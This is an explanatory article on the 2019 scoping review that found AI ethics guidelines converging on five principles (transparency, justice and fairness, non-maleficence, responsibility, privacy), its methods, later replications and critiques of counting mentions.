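# The finding that AI ethics guidelines converge on five principles

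## How the 2019 study was made and what it found

An AI ethics guideline is a document in which an organisation states principles or recommendations for developing or using artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, companies, professional societies and campaign groups published dozens of them in the second half of the 2010s. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who worked at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, collected 84 and compared their contents. Nature Machine Intelligence published the final version of their review in September 2019. Each of five principles appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (not causing harm), responsibility, and privacy. The documents differed widely on what those principles mean, why they matter, what and whom they apply to, and how to carry them out.

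### Why organisations wrote guidelines

The wave of AI ethics guidelines began around 2016, during a boom in AI. *Global AI Ethics Documents* (Schiff, Laas and colleagues, 2022) traces the boom to faster processors, which made deep neural networks practical, and to the masses of data produced by online shopping, search and social media. Worries about lost jobs, surveillance and biased decisions on loans or hiring grew alongside it. An earlier paper from the same group, *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020), sorted the possible motives for writing a guideline into six. An issuer may want to benefit society, or to gain an economic or political advantage. It may be planning its own conduct, or trying to influence others, for example by offering voluntary standards so that legislators hold off on stricter rules. It may also want to look responsible,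 or to look like a leader, as when India's 2018 strategy paper listed five countries that had already published theirs and concluded that India should "take the plunge". The group had no systematic way to tell which motive lay behind a given document, so these six are only possibilities, and nobody has measured how common each one is.

Guidelines of this kind are soft law, meaning norms that aim to persuade and are not legally binding, unlike the hard law that legislatures pass. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, expected only piecemeal regulation of AI in the near term and predicted that soft law would mostly fill the resulting "governance gap". Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant explain in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that any organisation can write a guideline, amend it quickly and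 apply it across borders, but that the main weakness of soft law is that no government enforces it. *Soft law 2.0*, an article from the same Arizona State project, counts 634 soft-law programmes on AI up to the end of 2019 and dates over 94% of them to the last five years of that period. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch labelled each entry in its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* as a recommendation, a voluntary commitment or a binding agreement. Of the documents in both the inventory and the 84, only two are labelled binding, one from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and one from the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica.

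### Collecting the 84 documents

Jobin and colleagues carried out a scoping review, a structured search that maps what exists on a subject without grading its quality. Organisations post AI guidelines on websites as "grey literature", which scholarly databases do not index, and no central register of the guidelines existed. The team therefore wrote its own search protocol, adapting PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews, and tested it before beginning the review.

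The researchers started with four web pages that collect links to documents on AI ethics and policy. Two belonged to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, one to the philosopher Paula Boddington and one to the roboticist Alan Winfield. These pages yielded 68 records. Thirty met the criteria, and removing duplicates left 27.

The authors then logged out of their Google accounts, cleared their cookies and searched Google for "AI principles", "AI guidelines", "ethical AI" and the same three phrases with "artificial intelligence" spelled out. They opened the first 30 results for each of the six phrases, 180 links in all. They found ten new guidelines directly and three more through articles that discussed guidelines. They checked results 31 to 200, another 1,020 links, for guidelines only and found 15.

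The researchers then used citation chaining. They read the text and reference lists of the documents they already had, looked up any guidelines mentioned there, and repeated the process until they found nothing new. This added 17 documents. They also monitored new publications during the analysis, until 23 April 2019, and added 12 more, bringing the total to 84. These included the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group had released two weeks before that date.

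To qualify, a document had to meet four conditions:

- its language was English, German, French, Italian or Greek, the languages the researchers spoke;
- an institution, public or private, had issued it;
- its title or description referred to AI or to something equivalent, such as algorithms, machine learning or automated driving;
- it took a normative stance, for instance by calling itself a set of principles or by using prescriptive language.

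The study excluded legislation, official standards, academic articles, books, journalism and anything by an individual author. The last rule kept out a 2009 paper by Robin Murphy and David Woods, whose three laws of responsible robotics are in Winfield's list as published in Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI*. The study often used only one part of a long report, such as the section on an "AI Code" in the House of Lords report on AI, or the section on ethics, privacy and security in India's national strategy. It also counted successive publications separately, so the sample includes two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineering association IEEE, and three yearly reports from the AI Now Institute in New York.

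### From 3,457 codes to eleven principles

Coding means tagging passages of text with labels (codes) and then sorting the labels into groups. One researcher went through the whole collection in NVivo, a program for analysing qualitative data, and tagged every relevant passage. This first pass was inductive, meaning the researcher made up labels while reading instead of working from a fixed list. It produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. The others covered topics such as datasets, testing, funding, regulation and the people a guideline addressed.

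Two researchers then assigned each code to a category and grouped the categories. For the ethical codes they relied on the existing literature of moral philosophy, the source of names like "beneficence" and "non-maleficence". Of the thirteen resulting categories, the authors merged two into others with very similar meanings, which left eleven. A second round of coding established how often each occurred. Finally, the authors checked the result by reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy in which one adjusts general principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit.

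| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share | Main codes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | transparency, explainability, interpretability, communication, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | justice, fairness, equality, inclusion, (non-)bias, (non-)discrimination, diversity, redress, access |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% | non-maleficence, safety, security, harm, protection, precaution, bodily or mental integrity |
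| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | responsibility, accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% | privacy, personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% | benefits, well-being, peace, social good, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | freedom, autonomy, consent, choice, self-determination, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | sustainability, environment, energy |
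| Dignity | 13 | 15% | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | solidarity, social security, cohesion |

The right-hand column shows what each number counts. A guideline with a passage on security or safety counted toward non-maleficence even if it never used that word. The rows also differ in breadth. Justice and fairness covers more than a dozen labels, from equality to the right to challenge a decision, while trust and dignity each have only one.

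No principle appeared in every document, and even transparency, the most common, was missing from eleven. Jobin and colleagues used "convergence" to mean that more than half of the documents mentioned a principle, which required at least 43 of the 84. Five principles met that threshold, and beneficence fell two documents short. They described the convergence across different kinds of issuer cautiously, as "apparent" in the preprint and "emerging" in the journal version.

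They also offered guesses about the ranking. Transparency may rank first because it supports the other principles. For instance, an outsider can hardly check a system for bias without information about how it works. Negativity bias, the general human tendency to give bad things more weight than good ones, could explain why more guidelines dealt with avoiding harm than with doing good. The emphasis on harm could equally be a precaution to keep developers in check, and the counts don't show which explanation is right.

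### How the guidelines diverge

Jobin and colleagues also found in the tagged passages that issuers using the same word for a principle differed in four respects: how they interpreted it, why they thought it important, which issues, domains or actors they applied it to, and how they proposed to put it into practice. All eleven principles showed such differences, including the five on which the documents converged.

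Guidelines that call for transparency differ on what should be disclosed. The Council of Europe's charter on AI in courts and a position paper by the Greens in the European Parliament both mention source code. A group of researchers on fairness in machine learning called for explanations in non-technical terms. Other issuers wanted disclosure of a system's limitations, the use of data, or the money invested in AI. Most presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, though some valued it for legal reasons or as a way to win trust, and a few tied it to democracy. The methods they proposed depended partly on the type of issuer. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. The choice of method matters because an audit lets someone other than the developer check the system,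 whereas a company can build an explanation tool without giving outsiders access.

On the principle of justice and fairness, companies wrote about fairness and unwanted bias, and much less about discrimination. Public bodies focused particularly on jobs and the effects of AI on democracy. The proposed remedies ranged from technical measures, such as standards or norms written into software, to legal routes for the people affected. The Toronto Declaration, by the campaign groups Access Now and Amnesty International, took the legal approach and demanded redress. A developer could follow all the technical proposals and still give a rejected loan applicant no way to appeal.

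Issuers disagreed about whether non-maleficence allows any harm. Some, including Deutsche Telekom and the European Commission's expert group, said AI should never cause foreseeable or unintentional harm. Many others implied that some damage may be unavoidable; several, including the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, asked for the risks to be assessed. Harm usually meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury, but a few issuers added the loss of trust or human skills. Some, including the union federation UNI Global, opposed military uses outright, while others only noted that the same technology can serve several purposes.

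The guidelines differ most plainly on responsibility, because they disagree about who can be responsible at all. The British software company Sage published a code for business AI in 2017. The Progressive Accountant's *Sage promotes AI ethics code* gives its second principle as "AI must be held to account and so must users." The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British research funder, had taken the opposite position in rules it issued several years earlier. *Principles of Robotics* (2016) gives their wording as "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." Jobin and colleagues cited Sage as the example of holding AI accountable in a human-like manner, which is accurate but incomplete, since Sage's sentence also names users. Issuers who placed responsibility on people disagreed about whether it lay with developers, designers, institutions or the industry. Few defined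 "responsibility." Some wanted to settle liability in advance, in contracts if possible, and others wanted to protect whistleblowers or teach ethics to engineers.

Some documents, such as those from the House of Lords committee and the Partnership on AI, an industry-led alliance, treated privacy as a value to uphold. Others, such as those from Telefónica and the international conference of data protection commissioners, treated it as a right to protect. The issuers made three kinds of proposals for protecting privacy. One was technical measures such as differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to data so that results reveal almost nothing about any one person. The others were more research and public awareness, and regulation, either through compliance with existing law or through new rules written for AI.

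The less common principles varied just as much. "Beneficence" could be meant to benefit a company's customers, humanity, or, in the Montréal Declaration, all sentient creatures. IBM treated trust in AI as indispensable, while a French research alliance warned against too much of it. There were also tensions within single documents. In Naratek's *The world is divided over ethical artificial intelligence*, a report from the news agency Keystone-SDA, Jobin gave the example of a guideline that asks for larger datasets to prevent discrimination but also promises users control over their data. She called these contradictions astonishing.

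### Who issued the guidelines

Private companies issued 19 of the 84 documents, government agencies 18, academic and research institutions nine, intergovernmental or supranational bodies eight, and non-profit organisations and professional societies seven each. Alliances of companies issued four. A research alliance, a science foundation, a union federation and a political party issued one each. Four documents had issuers of mixed type, and four fitted no category. Counting company alliances with the companies and intergovernmental bodies with the governments gives 23 documents from the private sector and 26 from the public sector. The authors took this near-balance as a sign that AI ethics concerned both.

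The intended readers varied too. Twenty-seven documents addressed several groups, and 24 addressed the issuer's own staff, members or sphere of activity. Thirteen named no audience. A company's code for its own employees is quite different from a campaign group's list of demands to governments, yet each adds one to the count for every principle it mentions.

The sample leans heavily towards rich countries. The published version counts 21 documents from the United States and 13 from the United Kingdom, together 40% of the total. The preprint counts 20 and 14 because it placed the Information Accountability Foundation in the UK rather than the US. The European Union, excluding the UK, accounts for 19 documents, of which 13 came from member states and six are listed under the EU itself. One of those six came from the Council of Europe, which is a separate organisation. Japan had four. Canada,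 Australia, India, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Iceland and Norway had one each. The list contains no document from a Chinese issuer. African and South American countries appear only through their membership of international organisations.

Jobin and her co-authors saw this distribution as a power imbalance that risked leaving local knowledge, cultural pluralism and global fairness out of the discussion. "The global south is missing in the landscape," Jobin said in Science|Business' *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019). She worried that regulations and treaties would build on the principles already published, and that regions without any would have to accept the outcome. Part of the gap may come from the search method, though the study cannot show how much. The search covered five European languages and used English phrases, so it was unlikely to find guidelines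 in Chinese or Arabic.

### Stated limitations and recommendations

Jobin and colleagues acknowledged that the language problem may have skewed the sample towards English results. They also noted that a search of grey literature is harder to repeat than a search of a scholarly database, and more open to bias. Google tailors results to the user, a risk they tried to reduce by using broad search terms and reading far down the results. New guidelines kept appearing, and by the time the article came out, Jobin put the number at more than 90.

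Qualitative coding depends on judgement. The study's limitations section describes two reviewers coding independently, but according to its methods section, one researcher did the initial tagging and a second joined for the grouping. This is a weaker safeguard than the limitations section suggests, because any passage the first reader overlooked would have been missing from the later steps. Such omissions are unlikely to change the place of transparency, which was found in 73 documents, but they matter more for principles found in about half of the documents reviewed.

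The study's recommendations respond more to the differences among the guidelines than to their agreement. It urged the organisations that issue guidelines to cooperate and seek common ground on both principles and implementation, with intergovernmental organisations mediating and the people affected participating from the bottom up. Where regions disagree for moral or cultural reasons, it suggested setting up ways to deliberate over the disagreement and warned against erasing it. It also called for more attention to dignity, solidarity and sustainability, the last because AI consumes large amounts of energy, and asked policymakers to clarify how guidelines relate to existing law. Ienca and Vayena (2020) returned to the subject in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, written for a Council of Europe committee.

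Two further proposals concern institutions. Technical standards, such as those from the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* project, could make the principles more uniform, although the study left open whether standards would influence individual engineers or only policy. Independent review boards, which already vet academic research for ethical problems, could examine scientific uses of AI, but they would not cover most AI that companies and governments deploy unless their remit grew considerably.

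## The case that the agreement is real and useful

Several other research groups have sorted AI ethics guidelines by principle, using different documents and counting rules. Transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy rank high in nearly all of their results. This repetition is the main reason to take the agreement seriously, because a quirk in one team's search or labels would be unlikely to recur in the work of teams in China, Germany, the United States and Brazil. The practical argument is that governments have put the same themes into intergovernmental texts, including a treaty, so states with very different politics can at least accept the list.

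### Counts by other teams

One of the earliest counts came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, compared 27 proposals by computer. They chose ten topics in advance and gave each a list of keywords. They then lengthened the lists with word vectors, which represent words as strings of numbers so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. For "fairness", this added "fair", "unfair" and "unfairness". They counted a proposal as covering a topic if it contained any word on that topic's list.

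The ten topics included transparency, fairness, privacy, safety and accountability. "Humanity", a broad topic covering well-being, dignity and freedom, also ranked near the top for companies, governments and non-profits, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The method cannot find themes that nobody listed in advance, and it can misclassify words with more than one meaning. Zeng and his co-authors noticed that "race" means competition in "arms race" but ethnicity in a passage about bias.

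Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, used a stricter rule. He read 22 prominent guidelines and counted an issue only if the document discussed it in at least one paragraph, except where a document was so short that it contained only brief mentions. Privacy and fairness each qualified in 18 documents, accountability in 17, and transparency, safety and the common good in 16 each. Passing references did little to raise these totals, so the totals are better evidence than a keyword count. Other publications give different figures for his study because an earlier version, Hagendorff (2019), covered 21 guidelines.

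In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center grouped 47 principles from 36 prominent documents into eight themes. According to *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36 documents, and even the two least common themes, human control of technology and the promotion of human values, appeared in 69%. These figures are high partly because each theme covered about six principles on average, which gave a document several ways to be counted under it.

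Corrêa and his co-authors argued that a survey of world opinion should include obscure documents as well as prominent ones. They gathered 200 documents from 37 countries, including guidelines on robotics and data science, which Hagendorff and Fjeld's team had left out. Each team member coded a share of the documents, one person rechecked them all, and the team sorted the principles into 17 groups. Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI* gives the percentages for the top five.

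| Survey | Documents | Method | Leading principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, 2018 | 27 | Keyword matching on ten topics chosen in advance | Topics include transparency, fairness, privacy, safety and accountability; no overall percentages in the text |
| Hagendorff, 2020 | 22 | Reading; an issue normally needs a paragraph of discussion | Privacy 82%, fairness 82%, accountability 77%, transparency 73%, safety 73%, common good 73% |
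| Fjeld and colleagues, 2020 | 36 | 47 principles grouped into eight themes | Fairness 100%, privacy 97%, accountability 97%, transparency 94%, safety and security 81% |
| Ienca and Vayena, 2020 | 116 | Passages sorted into the eleven categories of the 2019 study | Transparency 87%, justice 84%, non-maleficence 72%, responsibility 68%, privacy 64% |
| Corrêa and colleagues, 2023 | 200 | Hand coding into 17 groups of principles | Transparency 82.5%, reliability and safety 78%, justice 75.5%, privacy 68.5%, accountability 67% |

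The order of the five themes changes from row to row. Privacy comes joint first for Hagendorff and last of the five for Ienca and Vayena. The categories also do not match exactly. The 2019 study counted safety under non-maleficence, whereas Corrêa's team put safety with reliability and paired non-maleficence with beneficence. Still, all five themes appear in more than half of the documents in every survey that gives percentages, although the surveys drew on many of the same ones.

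In the Brazilian data, the same five principles led in North America and Europe. Among Asian documents, beneficence and non-maleficence ranked fifth, at 74%, and accountability sixth, at 70%, though accountability was still slightly more common there than in the sample as a whole. Emphasis varied by issuer, with 89.5% of government documents calling for transparency, 87.5% of company documents for reliability, and 88.2% of civil society documents for fairness. Transparency was outside the top ten in 2014 but ranked first by 2018. The survey is a poor guide to opinion in Africa because it includes only one document from there.

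Hagendorff's explanation is less flattering. He thought the agreement was genuine but partly reflected what engineers know how to fix. The issues that guidelines raise most often are largely the ones for which engineers have tools or could build them, such as software that checks a model for bias. Only two of his 22 documents dealt with hidden burdens like energy use and the labour of people who label data. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), another version of the Brazilian review, makes a similar guess about why transparency comes up most often.

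### The 2020 report for the Council of Europe

Ienca and Vayena repeated the 2019 review within a year for the Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which was examining whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. They started with four existing collections, including their own 2019 list, and then searched the websites of 45 leading AI companies. They added Spanish and Dutch to the five languages covered in 2019, and excluded documents from intergovernmental organisations. By 1 March 2020 they had 116 documents, including some from China, Russia and Mexico, countries missing from the 2019 sample.

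Transparency appeared in 101 of the 116 documents, justice and fairness in 97, non-maleficence in 84, responsibility in 79 and privacy in 74. The ranking matched that of 2019, and privacy had risen from 56% to 64%. Beneficence appeared in 58 documents, exactly half, and again narrowly missed the threshold. The pattern held in a larger sample, but this is a weak test of the categories themselves, because the researchers sorted passages into categories they had helped to create.

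They used software to compare regions. For each principle, they joined the codes from 2019 into a regular expression, a search pattern that matches any of several words, and translated the codes into German, French, Spanish, Italian and Dutch. A principle counted as present if the pattern matched at least once. This method treats every document alike and keeps the reader's judgement out of the count, but the threshold is so low that a guideline that uses the word "harm" once scores the same on non-maleficence as one with a chapter on safety.

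The comparison covered three groups of documents: those from member states of the Council of Europe, those from observer states (mainly the United States and Japan), and the rest. Privacy and justice varied least across the groups and were judged to have the highest "cross-geographical and cross-cultural stability". Documents from member states mentioned trust and solidarity more often than the other documents did, and mentioned dignity and beneficence less often.

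The evidence for cross-cultural stability is weaker than the phrase suggests. The third group had only 25 documents. Eleven came from China, India, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to the report's list of countries, and most of the others seem to have come from international organisations or issuers with no clear home country. No African or South American country had a document of its own. The comparison therefore works best for Europe against the United States and Japan.

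Based on the counts, Ienca and Vayena advised the committee to treat the five clusters as priority areas for oversight and possible binding rules. They argued that companies and governments were more likely to comply with norms that both had already endorsed. But they said policymakers would first have to settle what each principle means, and should not copy the guidelines' neglect of sustainability, dignity and solidarity into law. They also said soft law should not replace binding rules, which companies might try to avoid by promoting self-regulation.

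### A proposed synthesis

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls also arrived at five principles, by a different method. They compared six documents containing 47 principles and proposed a smaller set to cover them all: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. The first four are the standard principles of medical ethics. The fifth covers both how a system works (intelligibility) and who is responsible for it (accountability). They first published the set with a larger group in *AI4People* (2018), and again in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019).

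Floridi and Cowls propose a way to organise principles, but they do not measure how common each one is. Their five principles include beneficence and autonomy, which are not among the five that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena identified in 2019. Floridi and Cowls also treat privacy as part of avoiding harm, and they place transparency and responsibility under explicability. Their synthesis supports the view that the guidelines share a body of concerns, but not the idea that those concerns divide naturally into one particular set of five. The two projects were not wholly separate, as Vayena also co-authored *AI4People* with Floridi and Cowls.

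### From guidelines to intergovernmental texts

Three intergovernmental texts cover most of the same principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Neither is legally binding. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it once it is in force.

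| Principle in the 2019 study | OECD AI Principles | UNESCO Recommendation | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Article 8, transparency and oversight |
| Justice and fairness | Part of the principle on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Fairness and non-discrimination | Article 10, equality and non-discrimination |
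| Non-maleficence | Robustness, security and safety | Proportionality and do no harm; safety and security | No single article; reliability (12), safe innovation (13) and risk management (16) |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Responsibility and accountability | Article 9, accountability and responsibility |
| Privacy | In the same principle as fairness | Right to privacy, and data protection | Article 11, privacy and personal data protection |

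The three texts fit the five principles closely, and UNESCO's is especially useful here because its member states include the African and South American countries missing from the 2019 sample. All three texts also go beyond the five. The OECD's begins with inclusive growth and well-being, UNESCO's gives sustainability its own heading, and the treaty's list of principles opens with human dignity and individual autonomy. Few of the 84 guidelines mentioned dignity, so the treaty's drafters were not just following the most popular themes.

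Resemblance does not prove that the guidelines influenced these texts, still less that the 2019 study did. The OECD adopted its principles four months before the study's final version appeared. Drafters could also have reached much of the same list from existing law, without reading any AI ethics guidelines. The European Convention on Human Rights has protected private life and prohibited discrimination in the enjoyment of its rights since the 1950s, and Ienca and Vayena themselves pointed to transparency duties in the EU's data protection regulation and the American Fair Credit Reporting Act.

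In a few cases the influence is easier to trace. The unusual word "explicability" reappears among the four ethical principles of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group, whose members included Floridi and several of his *AI4People* co-authors. In June 2019 the G20 group of large economies adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's. *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* reports that a research team led by Australia's national science agency published an ethics framework in April 2019, which the federal government and New South Wales later adopted. That framework was one of the 84 documents in the 2019 study.

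The Framework Convention is a less certain case. The committee that received the 2020 report did the preparatory work for the treaty, and a successor committee negotiated it. Four of the report's five priority areas have their own article in the treaty, and the fifth is spread over several. The advice therefore reached the right institution and the outcome was consistent with it, but the negotiators might have written the same treaty without the report. The treaty also needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

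Shared principles have not led governments to regulate in the same way. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) compared official documents from 2017 to 2024 and described a rights-based regulatory model in the EU, a market-driven and largely voluntary one in the United States, and a state-centred one in China that relies on binding legislation. Common themes may still make international texts easier to negotiate.

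A more modest use of the list is to organize guidance. *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines* (Ryan and Stahl, 2021) arranges guidance for developers and users under the eleven principles from the 2019 study. For that purpose, the categories only need to be convenient and reasonably complete.

### Later reviews and generative AI

*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reviews of AI principles published between 2018 and 2024, including most of those above. Transparency, fairness, privacy, accountability and safety recur across these reviews, though not in every one. *An exploratory qualitative analysis of AI ethics guidelines* (Franzke, 2022) examined 70 documents and found that the leading themes were transparency, privacy, accountability and safety. Fairness was not among them. Laine and colleagues' (2024) review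 of 93 articles on AI auditing included all five principles.

Papademas and colleagues also matched the seven most frequent principles to the seven requirements for trustworthy AI set by the European Commission's expert group. They paired all seven requirements with principles but noted that professional responsibility, which they also list among the top seven, has no counterpart. Several of the reviews had included the expert group's guidelines in their counts, so some agreement was to be expected.

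A newer document from outside the usual regions also suggests agreement. In 2025 the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh whose members include Nigeria, Pakistan and Rwanda, published seven principles for ethical AI. The first four are accountability, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, and privacy. Sustainability and human oversight also have their own headings, but safety does not. Because the DCO wrote its list after the OECD and UNESCO wrote theirs, the overlap may reflect the spread of their vocabulary more than independent agreement.

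The surveys are less informative about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. None of the ten reviews that Papademas's team compared counts guidelines for such systems. Even in the largest, 64.5% of the documents date from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Corrêa and colleagues found that truthfulness, the principle that AI should give accurate information and not deceive people, was among the least mentioned of their 17 principles. They also thought the rise of generative AI had made much of the guidelines' discussion outdated. The five principles clearly led in the guidelines of the late 2010s. It is not yet known whether they lead by as much in guidelines for generative AI, where truthfulness is the other principle most likely to be mentioned about as often.

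## The case that counting mentions overstates agreement

A guideline that mentions a principle may define it, promise to follow it, question it or just include it in a list. Jobin and colleagues counted all these documents the same way. Their section on trust even includes the French research alliance's warning against too much trust. Sceptics therefore argue that the count shows which words the documents share, which is weak evidence of agreement among the people and institutions behind them. Ienca and Vayena, two of the study's authors, moved partway towards this view in their 2020 report, which concluded that the international community "does not agree on what constitutes ethical AI".

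### Why there are five

The number of common principles depends on the cut-off. A threshold of 40% of the documents would give seven, 60% would give four, and 75% would leave only transparency and justice. Beneficence missed the actual threshold by two documents in 2019 and by one in 2020, so if one more document had mentioned it in the later count, there would have been six principles instead of five.

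The ranking has two wide gaps, and the cut-off after five principles falls in neither. Responsibility appears in thirteen more documents than privacy, and trust in fourteen more than sustainability, but privacy appears in only six more than beneficence. Grouping the principles by the wide gaps would give four leaders, four in the middle (privacy, beneficence, autonomy and trust) and three that few issuers mentioned.

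Coding errors could also move a principle above or below the cutoff. Researchers who code text often report how frequently two people working separately gave the same passage the same label. Jobin and colleagues give no such figure in the main text of their article, so readers cannot judge whether another pair of coders would have found beneficence in 41 documents or in 45.

### Broad categories and repeated issuers

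A document can count toward a broad category such as justice and fairness in more ways than toward a single-label category such as trust. In *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021) used narrower categories, separating explainability from transparency, accountability from responsibility, and safety from non-maleficence. They found 49 principles in 40 guidelines. At least twelve of these principles appeared in more than half of the documents, including beneficence and non-maleficence at 67.5% each.

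Labels can even affect how a single text is read. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022), a comparison by continent, lists privacy and responsibility as missing from the OECD's principles, although the OECD covers them under human rights and accountability.

Four issuers besides the AI Now Institute and the IEEE were counted more than once: IBM, Intel, Microsoft and the US National Science and Technology Council, with two documents each. Keeping one document from each of the six issuers would leave 77 documents. Depending on what the seven discarded documents mentioned, privacy would appear in 52% to 61% of those remaining, still a majority, and beneficence in 44% to 53%.

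The documents also differ in kind, and Rudschies and her co-authors doubt that all 84 are ethics guidelines in the strict sense. The list includes a forecast of how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI, an American research plan and South Korea's master plan for an "intelligent information society". A long report has more room to mention a principle than a company's one-page statement. Seven documents came from data protection authorities or had privacy or data protection in their titles, so they were almost certain to mention privacy.

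### How independent the surveys are

Similar results from several surveys are stronger evidence if the surveys are independent. The 2020 report is not independent of the 2019 study, because two of the same authors reused its document list and categories. Even without the eight intergovernmental texts, up to 76 of the original documents could have carried over, which would be about two thirds of the new total. Because the eleven categories were already fixed, a twelfth principle was unlikely to emerge. The report is better treated as an update of the first count. An independent replication would need different researchers, a new search and categories made from scratch.

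Rudschies and colleagues came closer to that. They built their own sample from four databases and a web search, and developed their labels as they read. All five principles from the 2019 study still appeared in well over half of the guidelines. But the guidelines were all in English and came from the same wave of publication, between 2016 and 2019, so this result supports the categories more than it widens the range of opinion sampled.

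### Public, expert and private issuers

Rudschies and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which groups mention which principles. They chose similar numbers of guidelines from three groups: 14 from public bodies, 14 from experts and 12 from private companies. They went through every document twice and counted a principle even if it appeared only in the running text and not in a formal list. The table converts their percentages into numbers of documents and also gives the results excluding the companies.

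| Principle | Public (14) | Expert (14) | Private (12) | All (40) | Without private (28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 12 | 13 | 10 | 87.5% | 89% |
| Explainability | 13 | 12 | 6 | 77.5% | 89% |
| Accountability | 11 | 12 | 7 | 75% | 82% |
| Non-maleficence | 10 | 12 | 5 | 67.5% | 79% |
| Freedom | 10 | 9 | 0 | 47.5% | 68% |
| Democracy and rule of law | 10 | 6 | 1 | 42.5% | 57% |
| Contestability | 7 | 8 | 1 | 40% | 54% |
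| Sustainability | 8 | 5 | 2 | 37.5% | 46% |
| Dignity | 6 | 7 | 0 | 32.5% | 46% |

Freedom shows the effect most clearly. It appeared in 71.4% of public guidelines, 64.3% of expert guidelines and none of the private ones. The overall share is the average of these figures, weighted by each group's part of the sample:

0.35 × 71.4% + 0.35 × 64.3% + 0.30 × 0% = 47.5%

Freedom falls short of a majority overall, although most public and most expert issuers mentioned it. Without the companies' documents, 19 of the remaining 28 (68%) mention it. Democracy and contestability (the possibility of challenging an AI decision) would also appear in more than half. Any overall percentage depends on how many documents each group published, or how many the researchers chose to include.

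The groups differed on the common principles too. Only half of the companies mentioned explainability, and only five of twelve mentioned non-maleficence, so non-maleficence would have failed a majority test among companies alone. Among public bodies, 92.9% wanted AI to align with human or social values, compared with 50% of companies and 28.6% of experts. Companies did not mention any principle notably more often than the other two groups did. They favoured principles that engineers have tools for, as Hagendorff had suggested, or that the law already requires, such as privacy and non-discrimination.

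Rudschies and colleagues suspect that companies leave principles out of their guidelines out of self-interest, since more principles would mean more constraints on their work. The data are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Companies' guidelines also tend to be short and contain fewer principles, which would lower their figures for almost every principle. None of the twelve companies named freedom, but five referred to human rights in general, which include freedom. With so few companies, one document changes the companies' figure for a principle by eight percentage points.

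They also compared the "core" principles in four earlier reviews, by Jobin's team, Hagendorff, Fjeld's team and Floridi's team, and found that only justice and fairness appeared in all four. This comparison exaggerates the disagreement. Privacy is missing from Floridi's list because his team treated it as part of avoiding harm, and Hagendorff named just three principles as minimum requirements. The reviewers differed over how to group concerns at least as much as over which concerns matter.

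The paper's broader argument rests on value pluralism, the view in moral philosophy that there are many genuine values and more than one reasonable way to rank them. On this view, a principle that some groups leave out may be as important as one that all include, and a list made by majority count will favour whoever publishes most. Rudschies and colleagues want the groups to argue over their differences openly and test each principle on moral grounds. They do not claim the common principles are wrong.

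### Guidelines from missing regions

The 2019 list has no national documents from Africa or South America, and only two of its titles are in a language other than English. "How would you call it global if not everyone is involved?" Jobin asked in her interview with Science|Business. Later research allows at least a rough check of whether guidelines from the missing regions would have included different principles.

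They mostly name the same principles. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, which covers countries including South Africa, Colombia and Chile, finds that transparency, fairness, security and safety come up most often across the continents. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) counts about 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, and describes two bills. The Nigerian bill covers transparency, fairness, safety, privacy and accountability, which closely matches the 2019 list. The Kenyan bill names public good, safety and security, privacy, accountability, and diversity and inclusion, so it has a heading for beneficence but none for transparency. In Latin America, the governments behind the Santiago Declaration adopted all ten of UNESCO's principles.

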